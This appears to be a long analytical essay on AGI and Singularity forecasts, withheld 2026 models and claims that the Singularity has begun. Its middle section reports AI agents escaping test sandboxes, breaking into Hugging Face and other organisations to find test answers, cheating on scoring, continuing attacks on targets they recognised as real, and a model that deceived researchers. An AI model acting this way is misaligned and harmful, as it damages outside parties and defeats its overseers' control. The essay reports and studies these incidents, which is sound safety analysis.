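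They also thought explosive progress was more likely than vastly superhuman AI. That would make sense if they were thinking of something like Ord's labour explosion, which doesn't require a superhuman mind and so fits the deployment definition better than the growth definition.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to 2050, and much of the spread comes from different criteria for AGI. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, has two popular questions about when an AGI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

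The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), requires a single system that passes several tests. According to a copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki, one is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough. Another test requires general robotic abilities. In 2026 the forecasters' estimate was November 2030, about three years earlier than the October 2033 on the question's page a year before. Their estimate for the easier question, about a "weakly general" system, was September 2027.

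The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It regularly asks AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records, about the future of AI. Its definition of AGI is very different:

- The system is commercially available.
- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
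- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

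The 2050 date assumes that the event happens this century, so it understates the experts' caution. For the overall chance to be 50 per cent, the conditional chance must be 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional chance reaches 50 per cent in 2050 and 75 per cent in 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50 per cent somewhere in the late 2050s.

Both groups' forecasts could come true. A laboratory might demonstrate a system in 2030 that passes the Metaculus tests, sell it only years later, and find that it costs too much to replace accountants. LEAP's criteria cover availability and price, so they come closer to measuring deployment, while a successful demonstration can meet the Metaculus criteria. But the difference in criteria can't explain the whole gap of about twenty years. The panel's experts also expect slower progress than the volunteers do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*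 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were warning about.

Forecasts can also be misread when a panel's vote settles the question. In another LEAP question, panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the published account treated the answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still have answered 25 per cent if they thought a quarter of the panel would misjudge it.

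A separate Metaculus question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), concerns superintelligence. The estimate fell from 32.6 months in October 2025 to 28.1 in 2026. Counting 28.1 months from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the date for the first "general" system. This calculation is rough, because medians do not strictly add up and different people answered the questions. But superintelligence could arrive first, because the test for "general" AI requires robotic abilities that a superintelligence might lack.

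Some forecasts give a date and no criteria. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), examines the State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich scores his own predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. The last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", which he doesn't define. Lee contrasts this with the AI Futures Project, which gives a date for the "automated coder", an AI that can take over all the coding at an AI laboratory. People inside the laboratory, at least, could check whether that had happened. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Here "arrive" could mean either that someone builds it or that everyone else gets it.

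### Forecasts of the effects

Very few forecasters have dated the change in human affairs. LEAP comes closest, with a question about where AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35 per cent chance of being at level 8, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10.

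Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth, which is level 10. By that standard, the experts give the Singularity in the deployment sense about a one in nine chance by 2040. If a change as large as agriculture also counts, adding the 24 per cent raises the chance to about one in three. That is higher than the roughly one in five chance the median expert gave to AGI by 2039. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that some experts expect enormous effects from systems that fall short of the panel's definition of AGI.

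Metaculus forecasters also estimate how long after AGI world output will first be 25 per cent higher than in any earlier year (*After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, listed beside Barnett (2020)). That is faster growth than Christiano's first threshold, a doubling in four years. In October 2025 their estimate was 3.4 years, with a range from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it. In 2026 another group put average world growth five years after AGI at 7.4 per cent a year. If that is an average over the five years, output would grow by 43 per cent in total, and one year at 25 per cent would leave only about 3.4 per cent for each of the other four. It is more likely that the two groups disagree. They had 65 and 35 members, compared with 1,900 for the date of general AI, so neither figure deserves much weight.

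*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that over half of the company's staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong. On jobs, the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, which may explain why capability gets most of the attention. The survey does not show whether they are right to expect unemployment to follow.

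### How the forecasts have done

Most forecasts of AI capability have been too slow. In 2023 AI researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven, each with a million-dollar prize). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that another AI Impacts survey, of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

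If the solution holds up, a forecast less than two years old was wrong by more than 25 years. The 2047 date isn't necessarily wrong by as much, because machines have to master every task to meet that definition, so the date depends on the last task they master. But the error is a good reason to distrust the late dates in these surveys more than the early ones. LEAP's experts made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

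Todd finds that forecasters, who underestimated the speed of invention by years, did better at predicting AI's effects. Most expected no large change in output or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. They did underestimate how much people would use and pay for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. This record is a good reason to move the forecast dates for capability earlier, but not an equally good reason to move the dates for transformation by the same amount.

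### Which event does each forecast date?

| Event | Forecasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The expert surveys; Metaculus on general AI and superintelligence | Most date machines that match or outperform people, and give superintelligence only as an interval afterwards |
| Runaway self-improvement | The AI Impacts questions on an intelligence explosion | They give odds after high-level machine intelligence, with no calendar date |
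| Release | LEAP on commercially available AGI | The system need not be superhuman, and a panel's vote decides |
| Large change in human affairs | Kurzweil's 2045; LEAP on impact by 2040; Metaculus on output | Kurzweil's threshold is vague, LEAP fixes the year in advance, and few people answered on output |

None of these forecasts gives a good date for the release of a superhuman system. Metaculus's phrase "publicly announced" refers to a point between creation and release, since a company can announce a model without letting anyone use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later LEAP question about when a major government will restrict the release of a model, which could happen long before any model is superhuman.

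Forecasts also cover runaway self-improvement poorly. LEAP designed its late-2025 questions to learn about AI that speeds up AI research, but they covered test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, all of which could rise without runaway self-improvement. Mathematical models give dates for it, but the dates depend on assumptions about feedback, which nobody has measured well.

These gaps have a practical reason. Forecasters need an event that outsiders can check, and a runaway may be visible only to the laboratory that has it. Release is easy to check but depends on the decisions of a few companies and governments. A useful question would be how many days pass between a laboratory's first internal use of a model that meets a fixed standard and the day anyone can buy access to it. Forecasters could score their answers if laboratories published the date of first internal use.

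## AI models of 2026 that were withheld or acted before release

Outsiders can already make a rough version of that count for one 2026 model. None of the models described here is known to be superhuman, so none amounts to a Singularity on either definition. But they went through the stages a superhuman model would go through, and not always in the expected order.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because attackers could use that ability as well as defenders, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 others that build or maintain important software,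 so that they could fix flaws in their own software first.

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic's staff and many of the partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks. It had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and another in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Programmers had already fixed both, so anyone who installed the fixes was running software that the model had helped to change. Most of those people could not use the model and had probably never heard of it.

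On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to general users, 63 days after restricted access to Mythos Preview began on 7 April. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes Fable 5 as a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Counting the earlier weeks of internal use, the delay before general access was perhaps three months. Both figures start with one model and end with another, and Mythos Preview itself has not been generally released.

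Companies also gave some users more access than others. In October Anthropic set up three tiers for security professionals, who can apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks. OpenAI did something similar with its Astra model in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned a broad release but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Such a model has several release dates, depending on who wants to use it and what for.

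### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed that, because of safety concerns, it would not release the newer model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Such faults do the most damage when a model works without human help, which GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to do much better than its predecessor.

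The release decision worked here as a check, but it also hid a step in the growth of machine intelligence from anyone who follows only released products. The next Astra model that customers received was GPT-6.2, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*.

Cancelling a model's release only stops outsiders from using it. The company can still use the model to write code or help train its successors, and outsiders cannot tell from the cancellation whether it does.

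### Cryptographic weaknesses

Laboratories also withheld security findings that their models had helped to produce. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

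In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two new attacks that its researchers had found using Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave attackers little they could use. The weaknesses announced in December do affect some cryptography in use, although the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public.

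Behaviour outside the laboratories changed even though the details stayed secret. On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified networks, joined two other federal offices in confirming that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. (Their statement calls today's leading models "Super Intelligence", but this is a label, not a finding that the models surpass people at everything.)

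The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to withstand quantum computers. A presidential order in June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the whole move (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies backed the call for more speed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

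The secret findings did not cause all of this. The June order was already pushing organisations in the same direction. On 30 November Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on another kind of cryptography, and there were rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematical problem with consequences for encryption. Investors were reacting to all of that week's confusing news. The two laboratories' change of schedule is better evidence, because the laboratories knew what they had found and would have to pay for the extra work.

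Learning that weaknesses existed was enough for people outside the two companies to make these changes, without either company having to release a model or a method. Chalmers argued that just observing a simulated world lets information out of it, and this case shows how little information may be needed to change a government's plans.

The case also supports More's prediction that the rest of the world would determine the pace of change. Researchers found the weaknesses within months, but even their own companies, which have strong reasons to hurry, will need until 2027 to move their systems to safer cryptography.

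Secrecy may not protect people for long, because if two laboratories found weaknesses separately, a third could too. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read when they can. They could therefore use a model built in 2030 to read a secret sent in 2026.

### OpenAI's prototype and Hugging Face

In all these cases, people decided what would leave the laboratory. In July 2026 a model affected another company without any such decision.

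OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It reduced their safeguards to see the most they could do, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had got out of this environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

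The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. Most of the dates below come from the company's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
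| 9 July | An agent enters a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

Hugging Face detected tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It did not yet know which model it was, and the public did not learn the source of the breach for five days.

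The first two entries show that AI agents were already getting around OpenAI's restrictions during training. Safeguards would have been needed before training began, earlier than in the invented example of the three forecasters, where they had to be ready before training ended. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related problem in July did not know how significant the activity was.

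The agents caused this much trouble without an ambitious goal. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer that OpenAI's scoring required, but they had inferred from public documents that it would not be enough, and the intrusion did not improve their scores.

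OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the prototype and delayed its most advanced training runs while it improved security. An effect in the outside world therefore slowed the growth of intelligence inside the laboratory. The usual growth equations do not include this feedback.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three incidents Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. In every case the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

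| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated and continued |
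| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The three July incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. That rate depends on how many test environments had a faulty connection, so it does not measure how safe the models are.

Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations before its July report, and neither had noticed anything. The January break-in came to light seven months later, after Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6. Both the victim and the company that built the model can miss a break-in, though nobody could hide an economy that doubled in a year.

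In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when they made the evidence unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to conceal what it had done.

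A properly sealed test environment would probably have prevented all four incidents, so the earlier explanation was partly right. But a sealed environment is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

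Both companies had run their tests without the safeguards of released products. Anthropic found that Fable 5's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Without such safeguards, a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release.

### Deployment as a decision and as an effect

The break-ins show that the deployment definition can mean two things. The Singularity may happen when people choose to put a superhuman intelligence to work in the world, or when such an intelligence changes the world, whether or not anyone chose that.

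The difference hardly matters if release comes first and the effects follow. For the models described above, the dates often fell in a different order:

| Model | Built | Release | First known effect outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Weeks or more before 7 April | Selected partners before 7 April; no general release planned | Repairs to widely used software, by 7 April |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September | Cancelled on 28 September | None reported |
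| OpenAI's prototype | In training by May or June | Never intended | Break-ins from 9 July |
| Models behind the secret cryptography findings | Not disclosed | Unreleased when tested | Faster security upgrades, from 2 December |

If the prototype had been superhuman and had disabled the world's payment systems instead of looking for test answers, whether the Singularity came in July would depend on what "deployment" means. It would have come then if deployment means a model's effect on the world, but not if it means a decision to release the model, because OpenAI never made that decision.

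The narrower reading of the deployment definition excludes internal use, so a test inside a laboratory does not count as deployment, even though OpenAI chose to use the prototype for it.

In the cryptography case, the companies kept the models internal but chose to tell the government about the weaknesses the models had found, which changed behaviour outside the companies. This counts as deployment if deployment is defined as an effect. Defining it as a decision includes this case only if reporting a model's findings counts as deploying the model.

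The Singularity is better dated by the effect than by the decision, because people who lose access to their savings will not care whether anyone authorised the failure. The effect must pass some threshold, since malicious software on 15 computers does not transform human affairs. The decision matters more for precautions and responsibility, because somebody could have refused at that point.

### Risks before and after release

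Both readings matter for safety because some dangers begin long before anyone decides to release a model, and others depend on how people use it after release.

| Risk | When it usually begins |
|---|---|
| Theft | As soon as there is a copy worth stealing, which may be before training ends |
| Unsafe internal use | During training |
| Concentrated power | When a few people have a model, or its findings, and others do not |
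| Misuse by customers | At release |
| Dependence | When people reorganise their work around the model |
| Job loss | When employers use the model to replace workers |

Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in effect releases the model without the developer's consent. The thief can run it without the safeguards that the developer would have added for customers, and misuse can start while the developer is still deciding whether the model is safe to sell. OpenAI tightened control over access to its weights after the July intrusion.

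Concentrated power is harder to judge, because the secrecy that creates it may also protect people. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that the laboratories and the government know which cryptography is weak, while everyone else has to work from "breadcrumbs". As he understands it, the outside experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to the findings if they spoke.

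The case for hiding the methods is strong, because they would help attackers directly. The case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker, because publishing them would show owners of vulnerable systems what to replace first, even though it would also show attackers where to look. In its guidance, the NSA tells its operators to remove several algorithms without stating that anyone has broken them, which is a clumsy compromise between hiding the names and publishing them.

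Project Glasswing is a milder case of the same problem. The organisations Anthropic chose could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. A small company outside the group benefited if it used the partners' products, but could not use the model to check its own. A general release would have removed the partners' advantage and given attackers the tool on the same day.

Misuse is the main reason for such restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. The companies expected hospitals and water plants to be among the targets as AI made hacking cheaper. Releasing a capable model increases this danger because more people can use it.

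Dependence and job loss grow more slowly than the risks of internal use, because they require adoption. If a supplier withdraws an AI system, a hospital loses the ability to schedule operations only if it has already rebuilt its scheduling around that system. AI has had little effect on output and employment so far, which suggests that the risks of dependence and job loss are still mostly ahead, whereas internal use has already caused harm.

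The risks that arise before release continue after a company starts selling a model, because the company may already be testing a more capable one. Some of the danger will therefore come from models that customers have never seen.

### When legal duties begin

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to AI developers even before they release a model. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that addresses the security of unreleased weights and catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months.

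The duty to publish a report on a particular model begins later, when the company deploys it. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. If Mythos Preview was large enough to be covered, Anthropic probably deployed it under this definition when partners began using it to secure their own software, well before the general release of a similar model in June.

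SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Most kinds of incident on its list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could argue about whether they used deception and whether the test was designed to produce such behaviour. The law therefore covers the stage at which the intrusion happened but does not clearly require a company to report such an intrusion.

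The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, depends more on release. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before release. One duty can begin earlier, because a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Once such a model is on the market, the company must also assess risks that arose from its development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes not yet on the market, so a model like OpenAI's, which the company never meant to sell, could remain outside these duties however capable it was.

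A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for Anthropic's January incident and would never have covered OpenAI's prototype. It might also have encouraged companies to keep their most capable models for themselves. Regulators also can't assume that checks before release will find every problem. OpenAI's tests found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's.

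Applying the rule from a model's first internal use would close much of the gap, but the rule would have to count testing as use. OpenAI's prototype and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were testing how dangerous the models were. A law that required more of these tests before release, without setting standards for the test environments, could cause more break-ins.

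## Altman's statements that the Singularity has begun, and the replies

In June 2025 Sam Altman wrote that humanity was past the Singularity's event horizon. In July 2026 he said that we were in it, and in December 2026 that we were on the eve of it. Taken literally, these statements put the Singularity further off as time passed, but AI became much more capable over those eighteen months, so he was probably using the word for different events. Elon Musk made similar claims over the same period. The table shows which of the four events called "the Singularity" each speaker most probably meant in each statement.

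| Date | Speaker | Words | Most likely event | Does the wording settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | The start of self-improvement | Nearly |
| January 2026 | Musk | "we have entered the technological singularity" | Several at once | No |
| Late January 2026 | Musk | "Just the very early stages of the singularity" | Large change | No |
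| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Unclear | No |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Creation, loosely | No |
| December 2026 | Altman | "on the eve of the singularity" | Large change | Nearly |

Neither man seems to have meant release.

### What Altman had in mind

The 2025 statement opens Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so by his account it had not yet been built. The process already under way was the use of AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code with complete autonomy. That counts against the reading in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, which takes the event horizon to mean such autonomy. Kahn (2025), in *Past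 the event horizon?*, came closer to Altman's meaning by describing it as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

The essay also claims that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Altman wrote that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is one smooth curve. This is true of exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year will be 32 times larger in five years and was 32 times smaller five years ago, whatever year it is now. But no point on such a curve differs from any other, so none could be an event horizon. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, and on this point he is right. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same observation about exponential curves as Altman. He concluded, more soundly, that feeling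 we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are, since the curve looks the same from everywhere.

The comparison with a black hole has a related problem. Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, pointed out that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon without noticing a change. This would explain why Altman found life in 2025 "much less weird" than he thought it should be, but life would also seem normal if there were no horizon nearby. In general relativity, no local measurement can detect an event horizon, because its position depends partly on what falls in later, so the claim that humanity has crossed one is a forecast.

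The July 2026 remark is much harder to interpret. Altman made it on the podcast *Relentless*, in the episode "How to Start a Startup" (Morse, 2026), published on 25 July, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. He said this was the moment that he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, at the lunch table. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), they had talked about superintelligent AI, which suggests that he meant its creation. But a month earlier Fortune had run *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, which suggests that he did not think it had done so already.

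Altman did not define the Singularity, and journalists gave different definitions of it. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez defines it as AI that surpasses humans, and The Week as the point at which people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* gives the loosest definition, that AI becomes better than people at generating results. The article also cites an expert who thought Altman might be right, which is unsurprising given so loose a definition.

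By December Altman was talking about the Singularity as a large change in human affairs in the near future. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him asking on the a16z podcast how people are "supposed to live through the singularity" once AI makes discoveries at an incredible rate. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also suggested GDP might fall while the quality of life rose a great deal, because AI would make things so cheap. If he is right about GDP, Christiano's doubling test would never detect the Singularity Altman describes.

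The three statements would be consistent if the Singularity were a period, as in Vinge's soft takeoff, that began with AI's first contributions to AI research and will soon reach its dramatic part. Altman could then be past the start, inside the period and just before the dramatic part. This is a charitable reading, and he has not offered it.

### Musk's evidence

Musk made his January claim on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. According to LaPresse (2026), Musk described an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially, surpasses human intelligence and brings extraordinary abundance. His description combines the creation of AI smarter than humans, its runaway growth and a large change in the world, which need not all happen in the same decade.

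Later that month he reacted to Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. Fortune (2026) quotes him as adding that humanity uses "much less than a billionth of the power of our Sun". By that measure the Singularity has hardly started, and change on the scale he means could take centuries.

In the summer Altman gave a reason for his claim, writing that "AI is already superhuman at many things," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). This is true, but a pocket calculator is also superhuman at arithmetic, and being superhuman at "many things" falls well short of what creation requires.

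Other heads of laboratories were more careful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", which implies that the main part is still ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", which does not imply a threshold.

### Do fixed weights rule out self-improvement?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney published the most systematic reply, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?*, on 31 July 2026. They take from Vinge a definition that requires the system to improve itself repeatedly and machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. They find that today's AI meets neither requirement.

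Their case on the first requirement goes as follows:

1. Training fixes a model's weights, and the model cannot change them while it runs.
2. The model that broke into Hugging Face was therefore the same afterwards as before, and had learned nothing from what it did.
3. A more intelligent model needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.
4. AI can help by generating data or writing the software around a model, but people start the process.

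All four steps were broadly right about the products of July 2026, but they do not show that recursive self-improvement is absent. The runaway that Good and Vinge described requires only that each machine design a better successor. The machine doing the designing need not change, just as an engineer does not become cleverer by building a machine cleverer than herself. Riemer and Peter's objection works better against a popular version of Good's idea, like the one in Scientific American, in which a computer rapidly improves by rewriting itself.

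Some AI systems already make improvements that carry over to their own later versions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by Klainerman, describes two. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own coding software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at further modifications. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including those used to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman is right that neither system sustains its own improvement, but the reason is not that their weights are fixed.

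Riemer and Peter's fourth step is stronger, though it combines the claim that people start the process with the claim that they direct it. Only the second is an obstacle to a runaway, since Good himself imagined people asking the first machine to design its successor. In August, Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, accepts that a feedback loop is forming but describes it as "built, directed, and gated by human beings". As long as people direct the loop, it can go no faster than they do, which supports Riemer and Peter's verdict on the runaway. AI could overcome this objection without ever changing its weights in use.

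Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thought today's AI had a different limitation, a lack of continual learning. He compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This probably slows research, but one model can still contribute to the next, which can start with more knowledge.

Some critics also say the Singularity requires AI to be independent. Riemer and Peter observe that models have no goals of their own. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity would include AI setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself. But an intelligence explosion would still be one if it were carried out entirely on human instructions, and Good hoped for a docile machine that would tell people how to keep it under control.

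### The missing ladder and the Riemann hypothesis

On their second requirement, Riemer and Peter argue that the question of whether people or machines are more intelligent "does not compute". AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, and there is no single scale on which to rank both.

This is a good description of the present, but it does not make superhuman intelligence a meaningless idea. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and common sense. A machine that scores 9 and 4 cannot be ranked against a person who scores 6 and 8 until somebody decides how much each ability counts. A machine that scores 9 and 9 ranks above that person whatever the weights. Good's definition avoids the weighting problem in the same way, because it requires a machine to surpass everyone at *all* intellectual activities.

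AI's scores in mathematics then rose very fast. The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, is that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. This has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had improved a decades-old bound on how many of these points lie on the line. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the whole hypothesis. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist, said it might be the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics (Bauschard 2026, *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*).

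The proof makes Riemer and Peter's emphasis look dated, though it does not refute them, since they had already accepted that AI far exceeds people at some things. A reader of their article might have expected a problem of this kind to remain unsolved for many years, but the proof came less than four months later. Still, it is progress in only one area. On a test of new visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, which most people solve easily, the best model had scored 30.2 per cent in late July, according to Live Science. Stronger models have come out since, but a proof about prime numbers does not show how they would do on such puzzles.

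Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that for decades people had said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. They presumably assumed that a machine able to prove it could do nearly everything else. The proof is strong evidence that machine intelligence has grown, but almost no evidence of deployment, since it did not change hospitals, courts or wages.

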